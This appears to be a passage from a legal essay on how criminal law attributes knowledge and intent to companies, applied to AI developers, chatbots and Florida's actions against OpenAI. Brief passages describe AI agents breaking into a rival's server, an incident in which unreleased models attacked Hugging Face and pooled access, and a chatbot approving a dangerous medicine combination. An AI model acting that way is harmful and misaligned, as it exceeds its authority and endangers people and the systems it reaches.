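The pharmacy's customer can stop at the third step, because she only has to prove negligence to get compensation. A prosecutor who wants to convict the pharmacy chain of a crime of recklessness has to continue to the sixth step and show that somebody whose mind counts as the company's was aware of the risk.

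## Identification: looking for a person whose mind is the company's

English courts have traditionally looked near the top of a company for the person whose knowledge counts as the company's. In 1915 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, heard a case about a ship that lost its cargo because its boilers were defective. Lord Haldane held the shipowning company at fault because the director who ran it was at fault, and called such a person the company's "directing mind and will".

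Under identification, the court treats the director's thoughts as the company's own, so the company can be guilty of an offence that requires knowledge or recklessness. This differs from making an employer pay for an employee's mistake, where a delivery firm can be liable for a driver's carelessness without having been careless itself.

### The shop manager in Tesco v Nattrass

The leading case concerned a discount on washing powder. A Tesco supermarket in Northwich, Cheshire, put up a poster offering a shilling off. When the specially marked packets ran out, an assistant refilled the shelf with packets at the normal price without telling the shop manager, who was supposed to check the special offers and did not notice. A customer had to pay the full price, and a local inspector named Nattrass prosecuted Tesco under the Trade Descriptions Act 1968.

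The prosecution did not have to prove any state of mind. The company's mind mattered to the defence, which required Tesco to show that "another person" was to blame and that it had taken all reasonable precautions. If the shop manager counted as Tesco, he was not another person, and his failure to check the shelf was Tesco's failure.

In 1971 the House of Lords held that the manager was another person, and Tesco won. Lord Reid distinguished people who act for a company from the few who act as the company, normally the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers. If a board delegates part of its own functions, whoever receives them also acts as the company. Tesco's board had not done that. Its shop managers took orders from regional and district supervisors. The manager was someone Tesco had to supervise, and it had supervised him properly.

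The result seems fair, because Tesco had hundreds of shops and no system of supervision would have prevented every mistake in them. But a company can use the same reasoning to escape liability when its junior staff know of something much worse than a mispriced packet and its directors do not.

In *Catching the corporate conscience*, the Australian law professor Bant considers the rule largely unfit for large modern companies. Bant quotes the legal scholar James Gobert's complaint that it "works best in cases where it is needed least". The rule works reasonably well for small companies, where the owner knows everything, but Bant points out that it assumes a hierarchy in which the people at the top control daily business. In many companies, employees below board level each hold part of the relevant knowledge, and automated processes may leave very little for any human to know.

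Bant's example of how narrow the rule can be is a case that the Serious Fraud Office brought against Barclays over the bank's fundraising during the 2008 financial crisis. The alleged wrongdoers included the chief executive and the finance director. In 2018 the High Court refused to let the charges against the bank proceed, because the board had kept the final decision on the deals for itself and one of its committees. For those deals, even the chief executive was not the bank's directing mind. (No executive was convicted either.)

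### Meridian and the purpose of the rule

A more flexible approach came from a New Zealand case, *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission* (1995). Two investment managers at Meridian used funds under Meridian's management to buy a large stake in a New Zealand company, as part of a scheme of their own. New Zealand law required anyone with such a stake to disclose it as soon as they knew, or ought to have known, that they had it. Meridian's board didn't know about the purchase, so Meridian disclosed nothing.

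The case reached the Privy Council, a court in London that then heard final appeals from New Zealand. Lord Hoffmann held that looking for a directing mind is not always the right approach. Where a company's constitution and the ordinary law of agency do not settle whose knowledge counts as the company's, a court should ask whose knowledge was meant to count under the particular rule. This rule was meant to tell the market quickly who was buying. If only the board's knowledge counted, a company could avoid the duty by taking little notice of its investment managers. Lord Hoffmann therefore treated the senior manager's knowledge as Meridian's.

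Hoffmann read *Tesco* in the same way, as a decision about what Parliament wanted from the Trade Descriptions Act. He also warned against stretching the idea, saying that a company that authorises someone to drive a lorry is not guilty of manslaughter just because the driver kills somebody by driving recklessly.

*Meridian* makes the test harder to predict. Whether a head of safety testing at an AI developer counts as the company depends on the law being applied. Under a law that obliges developers to report dangerous test results, the head of testing should probably count, because he or she receives those results. Under the law of fraud, a court may well insist on somebody more senior. Bant observes that *Meridian* still requires a court to find one human being who had the necessary state of mind.

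### Senior managers under the 2023 Act

Parliament widened the range of people whose crimes can be attributed to a company in section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, in force since December of that year. If a senior manager commits a listed offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the company is guilty as well. A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in deciding how the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities are organised, or in organising them. The chief executive of a bank would plainly qualify, even for a deal that the board had reserved for itself.

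The list covers economic crimes such as fraud, bribery, false accounting and money laundering, but not hacking or injuring people, which are more likely to be the complaint against an AI company. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, set out to replace section 196 with a senior manager rule for every criminal offence. A lawyer has to check which rule was in force on the date of the disputed decision, because Parliament rarely makes criminal liability retrospective.

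Either way, the senior manager has to commit the offence, including its mental element. A head of product who approves a release without knowing of a danger does not become reckless because a colleague knew. (The offence of failing to prevent fraud, in section 199 of the same Act, avoids this difficulty because the guilty employee can be anyone.)

The phrase "substantial part" will probably apply to developers more easily than to deployers. ChatGPT is a large part of OpenAI's business, so whoever runs it is very likely a senior manager. A pharmacy chain, however, sells most of its medicines in its stores, and the manager who wrote its chatbot's system prompt may run only a small part of the website. That manager's knowledge might not count as the chain's.

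### The American rule

Under respondeat superior in American federal law, a crime committed on the job by an employee of any rank can make the company criminally liable. In the 1909 case that established corporate criminal responsibility, the guilty employee was an assistant traffic manager at a railway who had arranged illegal discounts for sugar shippers.

*United States v Hilton Hotels* (1972) had broadly similar facts to *Tesco* but the opposite outcome. Hotels in Portland, Oregon, were pressing their suppliers to contribute to a fund for attracting conventions. A purchasing agent at the Hilton threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not pay, although his managers had told him to take no part. A federal appeals court upheld the hotel company's conviction, even though the agent was about as junior as Tesco's shop manager and had disobeyed clearer instructions.

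State law is less uniform. For most serious offences, the *Model Penal Code*, which many states have drawn on, requires that the board or a "high managerial agent" authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the crime. Tolerating a crime takes less than committing one, and could cover an executive who knows what a product team is doing and lets it continue.

Respondeat superior makes it much easier to find a guilty person, but it still requires one. In *Hilton Hotels*, the purchasing agent knew what he was doing when he made the threat.

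### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, had been talking to ChatGPT. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said Ikner had asked the chatbot what gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busy.

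Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation a year later. The Florida Attorney General's Office announced it in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), which quotes him as saying that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". The announcement cites the Florida law under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it.

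Uthmeier's remark assumes a criminal intent that nobody has yet found. Under Florida law, a helper is guilty only if they intended the crime to take place. Identification would require somebody senior at OpenAI who wanted Ikner, or people like him, to commit murder, and nothing the state has published suggests such a person exists. Respondeat superior would not help much, because it would require the same intent in a more junior employee. Recklessness about what users might do is a more plausible accusation, but not enough for aiding and abetting.

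The subpoenas are nevertheless well designed for finding out who knew what. Prosecutors asked for:

- OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on cooperation with the police, from March 2024 to April 2026, with the dates of any changes
- organisation charts naming executives, directors, department heads and senior managers on three dates, the last of them the day of the shooting
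- a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT on those dates, with their departments and roles
- OpenAI's public statements about the shooting.

A prosecutor trying to identify a directing mind would start with the organizational charts. The full staff list would be more useful under a rule that lets any employee's guilt count. The policies could show which decisions were made at the top and which were left to reviewers. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) describes the subpoenas as covering how OpenAI trains its language model on these subjects, but the wording reads more naturally as a request for staff training materials, which would be better evidence of what employees had been told.

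OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity", and that the company had proactively shared information with the police (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). Her statement defends what the chatbot did, but OpenAI has an even simpler defence to the charge of aiding murder, which is that nobody at the company intended a murder.

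### The civil complaint against OpenAI and Sam Altman

The civil case is a better test of identification, because Florida has named a person. The Florida Attorney General's Office filed its *Complaint* (2026) on 1 June against five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nine of its ten counts, including unfair trade practices, gross negligence, defective design and public nuisance, are against all six defendants. The other, fraudulent misrepresentation, is against OpenAI alone.

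Florida is suing Altman personally to hold him liable for his own conduct, which is not itself identification. But if a court accepted that he was OpenAI's directing mind, the same evidence would also prove what the company knew. The table presents the main allegations as if Florida had proved them, which it has not yet done. Many of them come from press reports.

| Allegation | What it would show about state of mind | What would still be missing |
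| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production | He had control over the product | That he knew a feature was dangerous |
| In December 2022 he told the board that a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4, when it had not approved some of them | He may have known that the reviews were incomplete | That he knew, and what harm he expected |
| In 2023 he said that lawyers had advised that a model needed no safety review, which surprised OpenAI's general counsel | He knew that there would be no review, and perhaps that the reason was false | A link between that model and a particular injury |
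| In 2024 he overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o | He knew that testing was unfinished and went ahead | What the staff told him they were worried about |
| OpenAI wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 could give advice on committing crimes | Somebody at OpenAI knew of this failure | Who knew, and whether that person approved later releases |
| Altman has said that AI could end the world | He was aware of a risk | That it was the same risk that injured the users |

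The allegation about GPT-4o comes closest to satisfying identification because it involves the company's most senior person, a specific decision and a prior warning. According to the state, OpenAI moved the launch to the day before a competing release by Google and spent one week on an evaluation that needed months. If the safety staff told Altman that the model might encourage suicidal users, and he released it anyway to beat Google, his awareness of that risk would count as OpenAI's. If they said only that they had not finished the evaluation, he would have known that he was taking an unmeasured risk, which is a weaker basis for recklessness.

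The complaint lists five people who used GPT-4o with terrible results, including Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, but Ikner is not among them. So even if the allegation about the GPT-4o launch were fully proven, the facts pleaded would not connect Altman's decision to the shooting that prompted the criminal investigation.

Florida alleges that Altman deceived the directors, so the board cannot easily be the guilty mind. An English court applying *Barclays* would ask whether the board had reserved the release decision for itself. *Meridian* is more helpful to a claimant, because the investment managers in that case had also kept information from their board. Under a senior manager rule, a chief executive's offence would be attributed to the company if he committed it in approving a product and was acting within his apparent authority.

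Florida does not need to identify a directing mind for much of its complaint. Under its consumer protection statute, a violation is "willful" if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, which is a negligence standard despite the name. The penalty is up to $10,000 for each violation. A directing mind matters more for punitive damages, which Florida's statute allows against a company for an employee's misconduct if officers, directors or managers knowingly condoned it, or if the company itself was grossly negligent. It also matters for the fraud count, where the state alleges that OpenAI knew or should have known that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. Fraud ordinarily requires actual knowledge that a statement is false, and the state does not identify anyone in that count who had such knowledge.

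OpenAI's response, which WTXL's *Florida AG Uthmeier announces lawsuit against OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman* prints in full, describes protections for minors, including age prediction and tools for parents, but does not address the claims about Altman. The protections could help OpenAI show that it took care, but they are weaker evidence about 2024 if OpenAI added them later. Florida dates the parental controls to September 2025.

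Neither action has produced a finding. OpenAI moved the civil suit to federal court, and WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that the state asked the court in July to send it back. The judge agreed, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Uthmeier asked the state court on 28 September to bar OpenAI and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. No ruling on that request has been reported.

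The investigation was still open on 8 September, according to *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida* (Rohrer, 2026), and no charges have been reported since. Also on 8 September, Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (see also Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The proposal would make most sense if his prosecutors doubted that existing law was enough, though he may simply want harsher penalties.

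### When the person who decides does not know

Florida's allegations suit identification because they describe one person who both received the warning and made the decision. In AI development, different people often do these things. Hundreds of people may collect data, write instructions for raters, run tests and build filters, while an executive approves the release based on a summary.

Suppose a tester at the developer of the pharmacy chatbot's model asks the model 200 questions about combining medicines. It approves a dangerous combination in nine of its answers, or 4.5 per cent, and the tester reports this. A team leader adds the results to those from 3,800 other health questions, which produced only seven bad answers. The executive sees a summary showing 16 bad answers in 4,000, a pass rate of 99.6 per cent, and approves the release without anyone having lied or hidden anything.

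Under *Tesco*, the developer did not know of the medicine problem, because the tester was far too junior for their knowledge to count as the company's. *Meridian* might help if the relevant law was meant to make developers act on their test results, since a court could then consider the knowledge of whoever was responsible for receiving them. A senior manager rule fails because the executive was unaware of the danger. Respondeat superior, though broad, also fails because neither employee committed a crime. The tester knew of the danger but properly reported it, and the executive released the model without knowing of it. To convict the company, a court would have to combine the tester's knowledge with the executive's decision, and identification does not allow that.

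For a single release, this result can persuasively be defended on the grounds that the executive made an honest decision based on a summary that looked reasonable, and that a criminal conviction should require more than a badly designed summary. The defence is weaker if the same thing keeps happening, because executives choose how much detail reaches them, and one who reads every test report is in more legal danger than one who reads only averages. Wilful blindness covers an executive who asks for averages to avoid bad news, but not one who simply prefers short documents.

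The problem becomes worse if software approves the release. A developer could set its systems to publish an update whenever the test scores pass a threshold. No executive would then have any state of mind about that update. A court would have to ask what the person who set the threshold expected it to let through, much as the judges in *Quoine* looked back to the programmer.

A start-up's founder might train, test and release a model almost alone. Identification would then be straightforward, so the start-up could be convicted on facts that would not be enough to convict a large developer.

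### Whether an AI system has a directing mind

If a company intends what its directors intend, perhaps an AI system likewise aims at whatever its controlling part aims at. That part would need to have an aim of its own and to direct the rest of the system. There are three obvious candidates.

The training objective is the weakest candidate. It shapes the model during training, but it is not usually operating when a customer asks about cold remedies. It is more like a company's bonus scheme than its board. A bonus scheme may explain why the staff behave as they do, but it does not give them orders, and they may have learned to earn the bonus in ways nobody intended.

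A system prompt is present when the model answers, and it contains instructions, like the directions Tesco's head office sent to its shops. The Northwich shop charged the wrong price despite those directions. The pharmacy's prompt records what the chain wanted from the chatbot, but the chatbot may do something else. The aim in the prompt also belongs to the person who wrote it. Treating it as the system's own would move attention away from a person whom a court could question.

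The best candidate is a coordinating agent, which in some products receives the user's request, divides it into tasks, gives them to other agents and checks the results. Suppose a coordinator plans to obtain a rival's price list by breaking into its server. One agent looks up the names of the rival's staff, another tests which passwords work and a third copies a file. The first task looks innocent until an investigator reads the coordinator's plan. The analogy with a managing director holds quite well here. The analogy also helps if the coordinator asks only for published prices and one agent breaks in anyway. That agent's conduct departs from the plan, as the shop manager's did, and would be poor evidence of what the whole system was organised to do.

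This approach has limits. Directors differ from shop managers in authority and knowledge, but a coordinator may be another copy of the same model with a different prompt. If the agents share a tendency to cheat, it comes from their shared training, and a coordinator's plan that doesn't mention cheating would not reveal it. Agents can also work towards a shared goal without a leader. In the Hugging Face incident, some dropped their own tasks to help the group. An investigator who read only a coordinator's instructions could miss this behaviour.

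Identification also ends with a human being. Once a court has found the right director, it can use the ordinary methods for judging people to decide what she knew. Finding the coordinator only identifies a smaller AI system, which contains billions of weights but no further director to identify. Someone still has to decide what the coordinator was aiming at and whether its written plan is a reliable guide to that aim.

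*Meridian* is a better model than *Tesco* because it allows different parts of the system to count for different purposes. An engineer trying to explain a break-in should start with the coordinator's plan. A customer who relied on a promise about a refund is concerned with the agent that made it, whatever the coordinator intended. A prosecutor asking whether anyone was reckless has to look outside the system, at the people who built the coordinator and gave it access to the tools it used.

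## Aggregation: adding up what different people knew

Identification fails when a tester knows of an error but the executive who approves the release does not. Aggregation, which American lawyers call the collective knowledge doctrine, treats a company as knowing everything its employees know between them, even if no single employee knows all of it.

### The withdrawals at the Bank of New England

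The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. American banks had fifteen days to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single bundle of cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

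Failing to report was a crime if the bank did it wilfully, so prosecutors had to prove that the bank knew of its duty and meant to disobey it. The trial judge told the jury that "the bank's knowledge is the totality of what all of the employees know" from their work. Under that instruction, the bank knew the whole reporting rule if one employee knew part of it, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and the two head tellers on trial with him.

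The bank argued on appeal that the instruction had let the jury convict it for poor internal communications, which would be negligence. The First Circuit disagreed. Large companies divide knowledge among their departments, and the judges thought a company should not be able to plead innocence on the ground that nobody had combined that knowledge.

Even with pooled knowledge, the jury could convict the bank only if it found either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The jury could consider how the bank had trained its staff, checked their work and responded to warnings.

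There was plenty of evidence on this point. In May 1983, branch managers and head tellers had received a memo with instructions to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day. Employees had speculated that McDonough was a bookmaker. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". In August 1984, investigators told the bank that it should be reporting McDonough's withdrawals. It still had time to report the latest one but did not.

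All this makes the case an odd foundation for the doctrine. Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, describes a customer who used different tellers, so that none of them saw the total. According to the court's opinion, one teller handed over the whole sum each time. What the judge let the jury piece together was knowledge of the rule, and if the former teller was right, one employee knew the whole rule anyway. (The jury acquitted that head teller, so it may have relied on the bank's indifference instead.)

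### Why knowledge adds up better than intent

Facts are fairly easy to combine. If one employee knows that a customer withdrew $12,000 and another knows that the bank must report anything above $10,000, it follows that the bank must file a report. Facts also cannot contradict one another, so any collection of them is consistent. Aims do not combine this way. If one employee wants to please a customer and another wants to go home early, it does not follow that the bank wants to break the law.

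The same problem arises when a prosecutor tries to add up different employees' carelessness. In *Commonwealth v. Life Care Centers of America, Inc* (2010), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts considered the death of Julia McCauley, a nursing home resident with dementia. Her doctor had ordered that she wear a bracelet that would sound an alarm and lock the front doors if she approached them. An administrative employee misunderstood an instruction to clean up the records and deleted the order. Two nurses who checked the records the next month missed the deletion. In April 2004 a substitute nurse who did not know McCauley saw no order, so he did not check for a bracelet. McCauley went out through the front doors in her wheelchair, fell down eight steps and died.

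Prosecutors charged the company with involuntary manslaughter, which in Massachusetts requires recklessness, and proposed to add together what its employees had known and done. The court refused, holding that a company has a criminal state of mind only if at least one employee who acts, or fails to act, has it. The negligence of several employees therefore could not add up to recklessness by the company. The judges accepted that courts could attribute employees' combined knowledge to a company in a civil case, and they distinguished *Bank of New England* as a regulatory case in which the mental element was essentially knowledge.

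Some judges are unwilling to pool even knowledge. The D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010) concerned a contractor that advised America's nuclear regulator on recycling radioactive material while having ties to companies in that business. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises contractors who knowingly submit false claims for payment. The trial judge told jurors to combine the employees' knowledge into "one collective pool of information". The appeal judges held that this was wrong, objecting to "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge held by various corporate officials" (quoted in *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010), an alert by the law firm Crowell).

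*The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory* (Rich, 2016) gives a good example of how aggregation can go wrong. Suppose it is a crime to knowingly sell identical goods at different prices on the same day. One employee sells some shirts at ten dollars, and another, across town, sells the same shirts at twelve. Aggregation attributes both employees' knowledge to the company, so the company is guilty, although neither employee could have seen the problem. In effect, aggregation has turned an offence that requires a guilty mind into one of strict liability.

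It is unclear how widely American courts accept the doctrine. According to Elliott, most federal appeals courts have adopted it, though they rarely use it. The Massachusetts judges found that most federal courts to consider the matter require one employee with the guilty state of mind. Both could be right, because a court can combine facts known to different employees and still require that one of them had the guilty state of mind.

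Critics have suggested ways to narrow the doctrine. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that the cases really depend on wilful blindness. Elliott finds it contradictory to accuse a company of avoiding knowledge that its employees already have. He would reserve the doctrine for companies whose internal checks were too crude to catch what the law required. Suppose an employee of a tax firm knows that a return contains false information but is off sick when a colleague files it. Under Elliott's version, the firm could escape conviction by showing that the lapse departed from its rules and from how its staff usually applied them.

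### Three teams and one chatbot

Suppose the pharmacy chain has three teams working on its chatbot. The testing team finds that the chatbot sometimes approves the paracetamol combination, files a report and assumes somebody will fix the problem. The product team knows many of the chatbot's users have liver disease, which makes an overdose more dangerous, but has never seen the report. The launch team knows nobody has changed the chatbot since the tests, but thinks the tests went well. The chatbot goes live, and a customer with liver disease ends up in hospital.

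Under aggregation, the chain knew that the chatbot made this mistake, that vulnerable people would use it and that the chain had not released a fix. This would matter a great deal under a law that required companies to report defects they knew about. Such a law would be similar to the one in *Bank of New England*, and a company should not be able to avoid it by keeping its teams from sharing what they know.

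Recklessness requires somebody to realise that the facts add up to a substantial risk and go ahead anyway. Here nobody drew that conclusion, and each team had an innocent reason for carrying on, so the chain would not be guilty under the Massachusetts rule. A prosecutor relying on *Bank of New England* could look for signs of indifference, such as a pile of unopened test reports or an earlier launch that had gone wrong in the same way. But the First Circuit was applying a statute under which disregard for a legal duty counted as wilfulness, and a company can be indifferent to its reporting duties without anyone there being aware of a particular danger. Aggregation alone therefore does not establish the awareness that recklessness requires.

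A small change in the facts would matter more than the choice of doctrine. If the launch manager had read and understood the test report, she would have known both that the chatbot made the mistake and that nobody had fixed it. She would not have needed to know about the customers with liver disease, because the mistake could hurt healthy people too. Her decision to launch could then be reckless without adding up what different people knew, although the prosecutor would still have to show that her state of mind counted as the company's. So it makes sense to find out who opened the report before combining what everybody knew.

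### A conclusion that nobody holds

Companies also deliberately combine their members' judgments by voting. Suppose three of the chain's executives can stop the launch and agree that it would endanger vulnerable customers only if the mistake is real, such customers will use the chatbot, and no fix is in place.

| Executive | Is the mistake real? | Will vulnerable people use it? | Is it still unfixed? | Would the launch endanger them? |
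| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The executives unanimously find no danger if they vote only on the last question. But if they vote on each fact and follow the logic, they must conclude that the launch is dangerous, which none of them believes. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. They proved that no voting procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers to linked questions like these if it accepts every consistent set of opinions and treats all voters alike and all questions alike.

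A group can therefore reach a conclusion that no member holds, and the conclusion can still belong to the group. Thomas, drawing on List and Pettit, gives the example of the US Senate, whose attitude to a bill depends on how senators vote, not on their private opinions. If the chain's rules told the executives to decide fact by fact, their minutes would record a finding that the launch was dangerous. Launching anyway would look much worse than the case of the three teams, where nobody combined the facts until a prosecutor did.

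Even then, each executive could sincerely say they thought the launch was safe. But Ana thought so only because she believed a fix was in place, and she had just watched both her colleagues vote that it was not. Unless she had a good reason to think them wrong, she was probably aware of a risk.

The table also shows why aggregation works only for knowledge. If a court added together everything the executives believed, it would conclude that the chain believed the mistake was both fixed and unfixed.

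### What employees' beliefs prove about the company

This matters for evidence about what staff at AI companies think. In November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates contributed to the report. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

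These beliefs are largely predictions, and some of them conflict, so they do not add up to something that OpenAI or Anthropic knows. Two dozen sources are not a survey, so "many" employees could be a small share of the staff.

The beliefs are more useful as evidence of a warning. An executive who heard detailed doubts from the people testing a model could not easily claim ignorance. But a court would need to know who raised which doubts, with whom and when, and anonymous interviews do not establish that. Because the companies had not released these models, the doubts also cannot show that either company was reckless in releasing them. They are more relevant to internal use, since unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

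OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. These statements are evidence that both companies were aware of a danger and, if accurate, that they were taking care.

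Senior people have also acknowledged the danger in public. Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote in September that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". A prosecutor would hardly need the employees' opinions to prove that the companies knew of risks in general, but would find it harder to prove that somebody knew of the particular risk that later caused harm.

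### Measuring what a company knows

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes replacing the search for a knowing employee with a measurement. The proposal builds on the same theory of the extended mind as Diamantis's. Perrier would measure a company's knowledge of a fact by how quickly and reliably the company could establish it. In slightly simplified notation, the score for one way of finding out, such as searching the company's test reports with an AI tool, is

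s = (1 − e) / (1 + T/τ)

where T is the time or other cost that the search is expected to take, τ is a reference time that depends on the context, and e is the total error rate:

e = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − g)(1 − v)

Here r is the chance that the search retrieves the wrong documents, g is the chance that a language model misstates what the retrieved documents say, and v is the chance that the final check goes wrong. The company's overall score is the highest score among its available methods. If that score reaches a threshold, θ, the company counts as knowing the fact.

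Suppose the pharmacy chain could have found the paracetamol problem with a two-minute search, with error rates of 5, 3 and 2 per cent, or about 10 per cent in total. If the reference time is an hour, the score is 0.87, and with a threshold of 0.8 the chain counts as having known. If the reference time is one minute, the score falls to 0.30 and the chain does not count as having known. The result depends heavily on the reference time and the threshold, which somebody has to choose, and Perrier leaves grounding the thresholds in legal practice to future research. Perrier also acknowledges that the formula for total error assumes the errors are independent. That is doubtful if the same language model both writes the answer and checks it.

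Perrier's only experiment used 62 invented company documents, some of which called price fixing "market harmony". It compared a firm that searched them by keyword with one that used an AI tool to search by meaning. Perrier designed the simulation to produce clearly different results, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't test it on a real company.

A more basic difficulty is that the score measures the quality of a check, not its result. In one of Perrier's examples, a reliable monitoring system finds that a medical device fails twice as often as it should, and Perrier takes the resulting low score to mean that the device is unsafe. But under the formula, a quick and accurate check scores highly whatever it finds, so a court would need to look at the result separately.

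The proposal distinguishes between a check that a company ran, which gives it actual knowledge, and one that it could have run, which gives it only constructive knowledge. Constructive knowledge means that the law treats the company as knowing what it ought to have found out. If a two-minute search would have connected the three teams' facts, the pharmacy chain had constructive knowledge of the danger, which is a good argument that it was negligent.

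Perrier requires more for recklessness, as when a company sends driverless cars out in snow knowing that their vision system did badly in simulated winter conditions. The example works because it assumes the company knows about the results. If the results were in a database but nobody had read them, the formula could show how easily someone might have found them, but not that anybody was aware of the risk.

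### Adding up the parts of an AI system

Aggregation might also help to explain what an AI system is aimed at, because its behaviour often has many sources. Developers commonly train a model on several scores at once. Suppose the pharmacy's model was trained on answers rated out of ten for friendliness, brevity and accuracy. A cheerful "yes, that's fine" gets 9, 9 and 4, a total of 22. A careful warning gets 6, 5 and 10, a total of 21. Training that rewards the higher total will favour the dangerous answer, even though nobody who designed the scores wanted that.

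A training program actually combines the scores and adjusts the model accordingly, whereas a court adds up what employees knew long after the event. The scores can also offset one another, which employees' facts do not. If accuracy counted double, the warning would win by 31 to 26. So a list of what the developer rewarded is not much use unless it includes the weight of each score.

With a group of agents, it matters whether they shared what they found. Suppose one agent finds a password, another finds the server it opens, and a third learns that nobody watches the server at night. If all three write to a shared file and read it before acting, the system has combined the information and can use it. If each agent's notes stay in its own log, only an investigator who reads all the logs has all three facts. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident collected access and information for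 the group, so it seems reasonable to treat them as pooling what they found. What they pooled still does not show what they were trying to do, because agents with different aims might collect the same information.

A single model can also contain information that has no effect on what it does. When asked, the pharmacy's chatbot might correctly say that the cold remedy contains paracetamol and give the correct maximum daily dose, yet still tell a customer to take both medicines. If everything a model could recite counted as its knowledge, almost any large model would know that the combination was dangerous, because its training text probably included the warning many times. But that would explain very little about why the chatbot gave the wrong answer.

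Researchers can sometimes train a small program to read a fact off a model's internal activity. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, they have to change something and see whether the answer changes. In a simple version that needs no access to the weights, an investigator could ask the chatbot the customer's question many times, with and without a reminder that both products contain paracetamol. If the chatbot usually gives a warning only after the reminder, the stored fact was probably not guiding its original answer. If it approves the combination even with the reminder, it may be failing to reason from the fact, or something else, such as a learned tendency to agree with customers, may be outweighing it.

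## Corporate culture and systems: reading purpose from how an organisation works

Identification and aggregation both start with what individual people thought or knew. Other theories start with the company itself and derive its purpose from its rules, habits and ways of working.

### French's internal decision structure

The American philosopher Peter French gave the best-known argument that a company can have intentions of its own, most fully in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984). According to French, every company has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart, which settles who decides what, and a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's. Some of these rules are procedural, such as a requirement that the board vote on large contracts. Others are the company's policies, meaning its general beliefs about its business and how it intends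 to run it.

In French's example, three executives of Gulf Oil decide whether the company should join a uranium cartel. Each may have a private reason for voting yes, such as ambition. But French argues that if they follow the company's procedures and the decision fits its policies, Gulf Oil has joined the cartel for reasons of its own. It would probably stay in the cartel even if all three executives resigned the next day.

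The main objection is that a company's intention is only a figure of speech. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that an act is intentional only if whoever forms the intention also carries it out with their own body. Gulf Oil's executives vote and its clerks sign papers, but the company has no body of its own to act with. A supporter of French can reply that a company's reasons often predict its behaviour better than its members' private motives do. That is good grounds for attributing reasons to the company, but it does not show that the company deserves blame in the way a person does.

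Diamantis (2016), in *Corporate Criminal Minds*, makes a more practical criticism, that French's model is naive about how complex companies really operate. Official procedures explain official decisions, but companies also do harm that nobody officially decided on. The pharmacy chain's minutes, for example, would not record a decision to approve double doses of paracetamol. The Australian officials who drafted a model criminal code in 1992 built on French's work, as Bant notes, but also took account of a company's unofficial habits.

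### Fault under the Australian Criminal Code

Part 2.5 of Australia's federal Criminal Code of 1995 contains the rules for convicting a company. It treats the company's conduct separately from its state of mind.

Section 12.2 covers the physical elements of an offence, meaning conduct, its circumstances and its results. If an employee, agent or officer carries out a physical element within the actual or apparent scope of their job or authority, it is also attributed to the company. This applies whatever the person's rank, so if a junior pharmacist hands over the wrong tablets, the law treats the pharmacy chain as having done so.

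Section 12.3 covers intention, knowledge and recklessness. A company has the required state of mind if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. The section lists four ways of proving this and allows others.

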